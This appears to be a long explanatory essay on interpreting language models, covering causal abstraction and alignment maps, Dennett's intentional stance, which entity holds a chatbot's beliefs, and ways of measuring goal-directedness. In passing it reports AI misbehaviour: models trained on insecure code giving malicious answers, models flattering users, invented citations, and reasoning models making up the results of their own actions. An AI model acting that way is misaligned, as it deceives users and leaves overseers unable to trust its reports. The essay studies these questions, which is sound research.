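Méloux and colleagues looked for the answer using two methods that researchers apply to larger networks. The first starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step that always fit the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

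A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.2 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 0.7. Both interpretations can hold as long as the neurons that depend on it can be interpreted to match.

The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using causal abstraction. A researcher chooses which activations stand for each of the algorithm's variables, a translation called the alignment map. The researcher then swaps those activations between two runs and checks whether the output changes as it would if the corresponding variables were swapped in the algorithm.

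Given the inputs 0 and 1, the method that uses OR and AND computes OR = 1 and AND = 0, so it answers 1. If the value of AND came from a run in which both inputs were 1, the method would have OR = 1 and AND = 1 and would answer 0. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly stand for AND from the second run into the first, and the network should then also answer 0. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted.

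Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 different maps with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. By this test, the network used both algorithms at once, in many places.

Larger networks had more explanations. A typical network with two neurons in each hidden layer had 38 circuit interpretations and 8 perfect maps, while one with five had 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 maps. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect map, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

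Some of these explanations are compatible. A network may contain redundant circuits, each sufficient alone. This redundancy is a property of the network itself, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". A circuit that works when the rest of the network is removed may also contribute little when the rest is present. The more serious problem is that the same neurons can be interpreted in several ways.

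XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four input combinations. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it didn't fall noticeably further beyond four functions. A language model handles vastly more cases, and each could rule out a wrong explanation. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody has been able to count the explanations that would fit a whole language model.

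### When the translation does the work

The maps in the XOR experiment were simple, since each variable stood for a range of activations in particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any neural network, provided that five assumptions hold:

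- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

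Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough map can compute any variable the algorithm uses from a layer that has lost no information about the input. When the researcher swaps a variable's value, the map has to turn the result back into activations, and these can be ones that make the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, whatever procedure the network uses.

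The theorem doesn't apply to a network that can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues found in a separate experiment that the same thing can happen with such a network. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they looked for has a single variable recording whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. If a swap changes that variable, the answer should change to "Kristi".

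The alignment map was a separately trained network. With this map, the algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights at 100% accuracy, for every model size tested. An untrained model can't complete the sentence, but its activations still depend on the names and their order. The map learned to detect this pattern and to produce activations that made the model output the right name.

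So a perfect score doesn't show that a network uses an algorithm. Two further results make this problem less serious. The map's accuracy was low on names that weren't in its training data, so it had learned something about particular names rather than a general method. And as the largest model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient. A linear map, which can only add up activations with different weights, did badly on the untrained model but came close to a perfect score on the fully trained one. Its score rose roughly in step with the model's success at the task.

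Finding these maps is also harder than proving that they exist. In another experiment, small networks had to classify whether two pairs of items were both matched or both mismatched. The researchers tried three algorithms, and one never scored much above 50%, even with a complicated map. They suspect that the map was still not powerful enough.

### Does a rock run programs?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar worry. They argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from an object's physical states to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program.

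Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds. If we label the first and third of these "A" and the other two "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. We could do the same for a program of any length by choosing the labels after watching the rock. If this counted as running the program, we would learn nothing about an object by calling it a computer.

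David Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened if things had been different. He described a computation's states as having several parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. An object runs the program only if it has a part corresponding to each of the program's parts, and its parts affect one another as the program requires. If a program has a cell that determines whether it adds or subtracts, something in the rock would have to make the same difference. The labels on the rock don't show what it would have done if one part had been in another state.

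Causal abstraction imposes a requirement of this kind because it tests what happens when one variable changes. But Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem showing that any algorithm can pass this test. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard this theorem as an even stronger version of the old argument, and think it plausibly applies to earlier causal accounts of computation too.

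Requiring each variable to correspond to its own set of neurons would block most contrived maps, but it would also hide real structure, because trained networks spread information over neurons that have other uses. In the task with two pairs, an earlier study by Geiger and others could not find the expected algorithm by looking for separate groups of neurons. It found the algorithm after applying a rotation, a linear map that mixes a layer's activations without losing information.

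### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted. They illustrate this with two circuits for the same task. One circuit checks whether the first two items match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results. The other also checks whether the first two items match, but computes the final answer in a single step from all four items.

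The second circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but we can infer this from what it does compute. When the first pair matches, the second pair also matches if the final answer is "alike" and doesn't if the answer is "different". The second circuit implements the first one's algorithm under a map that includes this inference.

Many people would say it isn't really one. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say it is, because we can use the map to intervene on the circuit and get the results the algorithm predicts. They think the intuition that something is missing is about explanation. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen.

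Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the results, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces, because the only new step is deciding whether two arrows match. If the child fails, we had the wrong procedure, or one that is limited to certain items. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect either success or failure with arrows. Sutter and colleagues had the same problem when they tried new names.

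Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that tested the idea on language models. The study used only linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a model, and found that this helped to predict the model's answers to new versions of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, a new version could use a different currency.

Restricting researchers to linear maps is therefore a reasonable rule for now, but a linear map would miss the nonlinear way that some small trained networks store sequences. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues point out that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may add something that isn't in the model. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and recommend judging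 each case separately.

Restricting the map also doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because their maps were already simple. Testing explanations on more tasks and unfamiliar inputs should help with both problems, since it gives a wrong explanation more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They leave open whether we need a single explanation, since several may be good enough for prediction and control.

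### Which questions still have answers

Two questions about code and training have answers, even if a company keeps them secret: whether the software around a model runs a search, and whether the developer used tree search in training.

Researchers can also determine whether a model's choices follow the myopic rule or minimax. Chen and colleagues' data could have favored minimax but did not. However, some other procedure could pick the same moves as the myopic rule.

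Researchers can also test whether a network uses information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues copied the activations for entire squares from one chessboard to another, which required no learned map. Their probe was trained, but it did far worse on a random network. The theorem about unrestricted maps therefore gives us little reason to doubt either result.

It is harder to tell whether a network's activations carry out a particular algorithm, such as minimax. Researchers can give a useful answer once they have specified which maps between activations and the algorithm's steps they allow, compared the network with an untrained one, and tested the match on new positions. Otherwise, even a perfect match could come from the map rather than the network.

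The evidence so far doesn't determine whether a language model follows the same procedure as a person, partly because we know so little about people. Researchers can alter a network's activations as often as they like, but they can't do the same to someone's brain, so they have to infer human procedures mostly from choices, response times and eye movements. Anderson's argument applies even to van Opheusden and colleagues' model of human planning. Two systems can also perform similarly for different reasons, like Dujmović's bird and car. Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether people and models both give up on hopeless problems.

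Some disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about both. Suppose we agreed on every step by which Leela's network scores its possible moves in parallel and picks one. People who count any comparison of options as search would call this a search one step deep, but those who think a search must be able to backtrack would disagree. No experiment on the network could settle this, because they are using the word "search" differently.

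The same may be true of some rival algorithms. When several descriptions of the XOR network fit every activation and every swap, missing information can't be the reason, because the researchers have all the weights. Unless we add a further standard, such as success on new inputs, there may be no fact about which description is true. Dennett also accepts that possibility for interpretations of people's beliefs. Two descriptions that fit a network equally well today can still differ in how easily someone can use them to predict what it will do next.

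## The case for the intentional stance

Someone who plays chess against a computer has to guess its next move, and can often do so without knowing how it chooses moves. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, uses this situation to describe three "stances", or ways of predicting what a system will do.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, by following the electricity through the circuits. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but calls it "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for instance to predict that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.

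From the design stance, the player works through the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. We take the same stance when we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin, whatever the bell is made of. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates moves and another that tests their consequences. Calling a program a search describes it in terms of such routines, and so from the design stance.

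From the intentional stance, the player asks what the computer wants, what it knows, and which move would be most rational given both. If the player has left a rook undefended, a computer that wants to win and knows where the pieces are will probably take it. The player can predict this without knowing how many positions the program examines. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent did better to treat them rather like intelligent people.

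The easier predictions are also riskier. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction also fails if the program plays badly or the player can't tell which move is best. One person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

Dennett's chess computer is a search program, yet its opponent does best by treating it as having beliefs and goals. "It searches" and "it wants my rook" answer different questions, so both can be true. Similarly, finding a search inside a reasoning model would not rule out beliefs and goals, and predicting the model well from its beliefs and goals would not rule out search.

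The intentional stance doesn't settle disputes about which procedure a system uses, though. To predict Leela's move, an opponent would look for the best one whether Leela was using its tree search or its network alone, even though only the tree search builds a tree. The stance can also work on systems that aren't human-like. Dennett calls the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", and he imagines taking the same stance toward creatures on another planet that share none of our feelings or habits. He would expect it to work because natural selection favors creatures that respond sensibly to their surroundings. Training on checked answers gives us a similar reason to expect a reasoning model to act as if it wants right answers, at least on problems like those in its training.

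When people do something unexpected, we usually suppose that they didn't know something or wanted something else, and we doubt their rationality only as a last resort. Neither explanation accounts for why Leela's network missed an immediate checkmate, since it had the whole board as its input and checkmate is the point of the game. Lin and colleagues had to explain that lapse from the design stance.

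### When a pattern is real

Intentional predictions can succeed only if the system's behavior has a pattern. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) discusses when such a pattern is real, starting with a picture of 900 dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, but a computer has changed some dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One could instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. If nine dots are wrong and identifying each takes about ten bits, the exceptions need only about 90 bits.

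Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, even if no one has thought of that description. If the computer replaced every dot at random, using the rule would not make the description any shorter. We may also prefer a simple rule that is sometimes wrong to a complicated one that is wrong less often, as engineers do when they use Newton's physics instead of Einstein's.

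Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbors are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and nothing in it is hidden. Yet one could arrange some ten trillion cells into a working computer that plays chess. Someone who recognized the pattern as a chess computer could predict what the cells will do by thinking of a good chess move, instead of having to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

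In Dennett's view, a person's beliefs and desires are a pattern of this kind in the person's behavior, and are as real as the pattern is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the pattern had to come from sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett replies that different processes can produce the same pattern. For example, a program can print the black and white bars sharply and then add random errors, or it can start with blurry clumps of dots and repeatedly sharpen their edges. By the same reasoning, a language model could believe something without storing it in any one neuron or feature.

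Two different patterns can also fit the same behavior. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they each make 100 predictions about her. Both are right 80 times and both are wrong 6 times. Brown alone is right 7 times, for example when Ella orders steak instead of lobster, and Jones alone is right another 7 times, so each has 87 successes. If nothing predicts who will be right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

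Dennett thinks that in such a case no deeper fact would make one account the true list of Ella's beliefs. He says the same of two people who interpret a machine as running different programs and disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says the question "Which Turing machine is it really?" has no answer. This is indeterminacy about beliefs, like the indeterminacy about whether the hill is a mountain.

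Some interpretations are better than others. Jones might say that Ella wanted steak but ordered lobster because a misheard joke had led her to think "lobster" was the French for steak. If Jones adds a new excuse like this every time the account fails, the account no longer predicts anything. Brown and Jones could predict more accurately by studying Ella's brain, but that would take far more work.

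### Real patterns and useful fictions

Dennett thinks beliefs exist in the way that centers of gravity do, and are not just fictions that help us make predictions. Nobody could find a chair's center of gravity by sawing the chair open, but whether the chair tips over depends on where that point is. He contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but no science has any use for it.

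Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the text chatbots write is literally meaningless, and that people who learn from it are playing a kind of make-believe in which it has meaning. Dennett's view requires no make-believe. Descriptions of people's beliefs and desires let us win bets. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, he points out, but nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

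A fictionalist can reply that false theories also win bets. Dennett doesn't try to refute every version of that reply, and he leaves others to decide whether his view counts as realism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter standard, under which a physical system contains a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. That would rule out the claim that a rock runs any program we like, because the translation would have to list a label for each of the rock's states. It should also count against the complicated alignment maps that matched an algorithm to untrained language models.

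### What a chatbot believes and wants

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) applies Dennett's test to ChatGPT. He distinguishes "deep" theories, in which a belief is an internal state that plays a particular part in reasoning, from "shallow" ones, in which it is a disposition of the whole system to respond in certain ways. He adopts a shallow theory, partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

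Frankish asked GPT-3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town a Balzac fan named Sally should visit to see where her favorite author was married. All the answers were consistent with the first. Frankish argues that from the design stance we could predict only that the replies would be appropriate, and that to predict their content we have to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

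This was an informal experiment, and in another trial the model said Paris. Berdychiv is also the right answer, so we could have predicted the replies by assuming that the model tells the truth. A wrong answer would make a better test. If the model sends Sally to Paris and puts the bride there too, we could predict those replies from the description "it believes Balzac was married in Paris", but not from the facts about Balzac.

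Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to language models. Dennett's method credits a system with the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model doesn't need food, safety or company. Frankish therefore ascribes to it a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player must answer each message as a cooperative person would. Similarly, we can ascribe to a chess computer a desire to play chess, though it does not enjoy winning. Frankish decides against ascribing a desire to predict the next word, because we would then need to ascribe beliefs about word sequences so detailed that the description would be no easier to use than the design stance.

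Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with millions of beliefs and one desire. But this conclusion depends on the models only chatting. He ascribes more desires to people because their words fit with everything else they do, and models now run code and edit files for hours at a time. If a model tries three ways of installing a missing program, the simplest way to predict a fourth attempt is to say that it wants the program installed. By Frankish's rule, that would justify ascribing more than one desire to the model.

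van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend such descriptions by their usefulness. If we see someone running toward a bus stop, we suppose that they want to catch the bus and can predict that they will wave to the driver. Asking a model "Do you know how to do this?" or saying that it has confused two things can be useful in the same way. It would be less useful to ask what a Mars rover wants while trying to land it, since a physical model serves that purpose better.

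Van Dijk and colleagues also explain why scientists might avoid such descriptions even if they work in everyday use. A scientific explanation has to fit with other theories as well as predict behavior, and mental descriptions of language models may fit badly with research that ties mental states to brain activity.

### An invented citation

Suppose a student asks a language model for a source on medieval beekeeping. The model cites an article that doesn't exist, but the historian and journal in the citation are real.

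From the design stance, the network produces invented references because it learned from many real ones what references look like. It generates a likely surname, title and year one token at a time, and nothing in that process checks that the article exists. We would therefore expect the format to be right even when the source is invented. We would also expect more inventions on obscure subjects, because the training data contains fewer real sources on them.

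From the intentional stance, the model wants to give the student what they asked for, doesn't know of a suitable source, and guesses, like someone taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. If so, it should invent fewer sources when the student says that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. But the model might instead mistakenly believe that the article exists. A model that guessed should be more likely to admit it when pressed, while one that was mistaken should keep relying on the article in later answers.

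Lindsey and colleagues traced a related error inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, the model named a famous paper by someone else. It tends to decline such questions by default, but features that respond to a familiar name suppressed the refusal, even though the model didn't have the right paper. A wrong answer can therefore be more likely for a famous author than for an unknown one, which would be hard to guess from the intentional stance alone.

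Dennett's player, programmer and repairer each use one stance at a time. Some people who apply the stances to language models now think that explaining a model's behavior can require mixing them. For example, "The model guesses because its training rewarded guesses more than silence" uses the intentional stance to describe the guessing and the design stance to explain it. Flattery can be explained in the same way. A model may work out what a user thinks and agree with it, and it may have this habit because training favored replies that users liked.

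If we mix the stances by crediting every success to the model's knowledge and blaming every failure on its training, we can explain any result after the event, and none can prove us wrong. So we have to say in advance where we expect each description to hold. For instance, we might predict that the model will name real sources on the French Revolution and invent some on beekeeping.

### What has the beliefs

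A model can play a character who thinks the Earth is flat for one user while helping another with geography homework. If the beliefs belong to the network, the network seems to believe both that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid this contradiction.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists: they think that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. They ascribe the beliefs to the conversation. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein suggests that talk of personas may come from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs for the whole model. He would count each conversation as roughly one agent, so the two users would be talking to two agents.

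In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) also ascribes the beliefs to the conversation, or more exactly to a virtual entity tied to its thread of stored text. A single machine is a poor candidate because it can serve many users at once, and different machines can answer successive messages in the same chat. Chalmers calls the states "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as expressing that belief, whether or not it has a real one.

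Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief. But Chalmers offers the definition only as the meaning of a new word, and according to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine. Researchers can therefore discuss what a model quasi-believes without first agreeing on what a belief is, but the definition doesn't help settle whether the model really believes anything.

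Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT themselves have genuine beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the test Cappelen and Dever use for desire. It lists eight features, such as acting to bring something about, attending to information that bears on it and taking pleasure in it. A system has desires if it has enough of these features. A model that keeps repairing a program and checks every error message seems to have the first two, but it is much less clear whether it takes any pleasure in the result.

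In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs and desires partly in the network's internal representations. Their reason, quoted by Friedman and Duede, is that we have much less behavioral evidence for language models than for people but "perfect internal access". Looking at internal representations is closer to Fodor's approach than to Dennett's. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that even Fodor's standard would be met by language agents, which combine a model with a file of memories and plans written in English. In that case the beliefs belong to the whole program, including the file, and can outlast any one conversation.

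Murray Shanahan ascribes the beliefs to a character. He, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role and that the network can produce many different characters. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. A person who had an object in mind would name the same one each time. The example depends on the model having no record of a choice. A reasoning model would have settled on an object if it had written one down in a trace it could still read.

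Shanahan (2024) adds in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that caution about the word "belief" matters less as systems gain sensors and ways of acting. We can't sensibly ask a simple chatbot whether a pot is full of water, because it has no way to check. A system with a camera could check, and its answer could change with what the camera showed.

Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, also centers on a character, the Assistant. On this account, a network learns to simulate many characters from the text it trains on, and later training selects and refines the Assistant. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argued that language models sometimes infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the text they are continuing. If so, training a model on a character's words could change its estimate of what that character is like.

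The persona view can explain a surprising result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Models they trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, but someone who secretly writes insecure code is a different character from someone who helps a teacher. Anthropic leaves open whether the network also has goals of its own, apart from the character's.

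*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) calls its position "realism about characters". It distinguishes characters that a model simulates in conversation from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins, and argues that we can make sense of the simulated characters as having minds. It takes no position on whether they are conscious.

The character and conversation views can be compatible. Every conversation with the Assistant may share the same general habits, while each has its own beliefs about the user. But the two views give different counts of agents. The trace in which a judge found seven voices came from one network and one conversation. If each voice counts as a character, one could believe that a draft was wrong while another defended it.

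### Thermostats and lookup tables

We can also describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, believing it is colder, and turning on the heating. DeVita raises a similar objection in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, arguing that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

Dennett accepts that we can treat a thermostat as a simple intentional system, but only one whose beliefs have very little content. As Frankish explains, the thermostat can't distinguish a room from a fish tank, or heat from anything else that moves its switch, so at most it believes that something is too something. Describing it this way also adds almost nothing, since the design stance already predicts everything a thermostat does.

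This reply is reasonable, but it makes belief a matter of degree, which weakens the claim that a language model has beliefs. If even a thermostat has a few beliefs, we learn little from that claim until someone says which beliefs the model has and what they let us predict.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test without thinking. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block argued that the intelligence belongs to the programmers and that the machine has none.

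Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation is 100 words long and only ten words would make sense at each point, there are 10^100 conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model can't store all of these, just as it can't store a move for every four-in-a-row position, so it can't be Block's machine.

But Block's point was about what intelligence is, so it doesn't matter that his machine is impossible. If two systems could behave alike when only one of them thinks, then thinking depends partly on what happens inside. People who accept this will find Dennett's account of belief incomplete. They can still use the intentional stance to predict behavior, as someone playing against the noughts-and-crosses lookup program could.

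### Borrowed meaning

In John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese, and uses a rulebook to choose which symbols to send back. People outside think the answers come from a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand a language just by running a program.

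Van Dijk and colleagues reply that if a fluent speaker who gave the same answers replaced the person in the room, nobody outside could tell the difference. We never observe other people's understanding either, and we ascribe it because doing so is useful. This is a good reason to ascribe understanding in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Searle, who asks whether the system understands, not how outsiders could know. The outsiders' position also matters less with a neural network, because researchers can examine its internal workings.

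Searle also held that a computer's symbols have only derived meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list means something only because people use it to mean something. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues similarly that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that the models' outputs can have meaning and can be true or false through derivative reference, which rests on what the system's designers intended.

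Dennett replied to Searle that our own meanings are derived too. He imagined someone who wants to be frozen for several centuries and builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot's goals all derive from its owner's. Natural selection built us to preserve our genes in much the same way, yet we don't conclude that our goals are unreal. Searle would reject the comparison, because natural selection has no intentions to pass on.

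Where a model's words get their meaning matters for whether it can tell someone something in the full sense, but it matters much less for predicting the model's reasoning. For example, a chess program that prints "rook takes queen" has taken the queen, regardless of who gave the symbols their meaning.

### Names and trust

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics" in artificial intelligence. If programmers call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he wrote, they may persuade themselves that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. He thought, for example, that the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement, and he proposed renaming it the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

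The same complaint applies to names such as "reasoning model" and "thinking", and Kambhampati's group made it in their position paper on chains of thought. But Dennett's method can pass McDermott's test. In 1971 he wrote that we could call the chess computer's states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still make the same predictions. If we say that a model is in state G0034 whenever it treats Berdychiv as the place where Balzac married, we can still predict where it will send Sally. A name is wishful when it suggests more than we need for such predictions, for example that the model could picture the town.

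Researchers who look inside networks can make the same mistake. Friedman and Duede discuss probes that seem to find a "truth direction", a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. A probe might also be detecting whether experts widely believe a statement, which usually matches whether it is true.

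Even a reliable truth detector wouldn't show that the model believes what it represents as true. A lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Friedman and Duede explain that acceptance changes with the practical situation, while belief follows the evidence. To tell whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it, they recommend changing the stakes and the evidence separately and watching how the model behaves across many situations, which a single probe can't do.

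The remaining worry is that people who describe a model as knowing things will trust it too much. We expect a person who knows a subject to notice when they are guessing and to mean what they say, and we can easily expect the same of a model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives a reason to be careful. An animal that shows signs of pain didn't learn them by imitating creatures in pain, but language models learned to sound like people by training on what people wrote, so imitation is a second possible explanation for their human-sounding behavior.

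Taking the intentional stance toward something doesn't require trusting it. The chess player assumes the computer wants to win, and so is suspicious when it offers a free pawn. We also predict liars and flatterers by asking what they want. Someone who thinks a model wants to please its users has good reason to discount its praise. The mistake is to attribute the wrong goal to the model, for instance by assuming it wants users to know the truth when its training rewarded answers they liked.

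## Which description predicts better?

People who ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps them predict its behavior should be able to show that it helps. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed a way to check. They describe a system once as a device that responds to its inputs by some rule and once as an agent that pursues a goal, then calculate which description gave the higher probability to the system's behavior.

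### Agents and devices

Suppose a walker takes ten steps in a maze, with four possible directions at each step. If the walker moves at random, any particular ten steps have a probability of (1/4)^10, or about 0.00000095. Now suppose the walker has a goal and takes the best step toward it with probability 0.9. If all ten steps were the best ones toward the same spot, their probability given that goal is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. We didn't know the goal in advance, so if there were 100 equally likely goals, we divide by 100 and get about 0.0035. That is still about 3,700 times the probability under random movement.

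This is strong evidence that the walker isn't moving at random, but it could be following a rule such as "go straight until you meet a wall, then turn right" instead of pursuing a goal. If one of 100 such rules produces the same ten steps just as reliably, the steps also have a probability of 0.0035 under the set of rules. We could tell the two apart by blocking a corridor. A walker with a goal should find another way to the same spot, while a walker with the rule will turn right and go wherever that leads.

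Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions of a system moving on a small grid with four colored balloons. In the agent description, the system wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step. In the device description, it chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10^14 different rules. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description gave its moves more than 200 million times the probability that the agent description did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description gave the higher probability, by a factor of about 940.

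The result depends on which descriptions are compared. One path headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent description predicted this path worse than the device description when it assumed a fixed goal, but much better when it allowed the goal to change occasionally. For a path of 100 random moves, the method gave the device description a probability of 92%, even though guessing each direction with a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the moves better than either description.

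Like the intentional stance in general, the comparison can't show whether a system searches. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But a device can search, because its rule can include a route planner.

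### How goal-directed is it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of choosing between descriptions. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that the system pursues a given goal.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on either its left or its right. The measure gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's value for the goal and β is how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The researchers use whichever β fits best. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting prediction is 0.8 for the cheese and 0.2 for the other side. The score is the average natural logarithm of these probabilities, minus the logarithm for a pure guess:

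0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. So would one that always ran away, since its moves are just as clearly related to the cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible goal-directedness score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something other than the text itself, such as whether a program the model writes will run.

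Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse moving toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same moves may fit all three goals. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but the fit isn't arbitrary, because once we have listed the goals, we can replace the cheese with bread and see which predictions fail.

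A low score can also mean that a system lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much of its ability a model uses. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement is inexact. The researchers first test how well the model measures blocks when that is its only task. Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 cm on average, and the model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it can. If its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

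Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. The models typically took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Someone who reasoned that "it wants the tallest tower and knows how to measure" would have expected more care. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, and the eight models they did test are now old.

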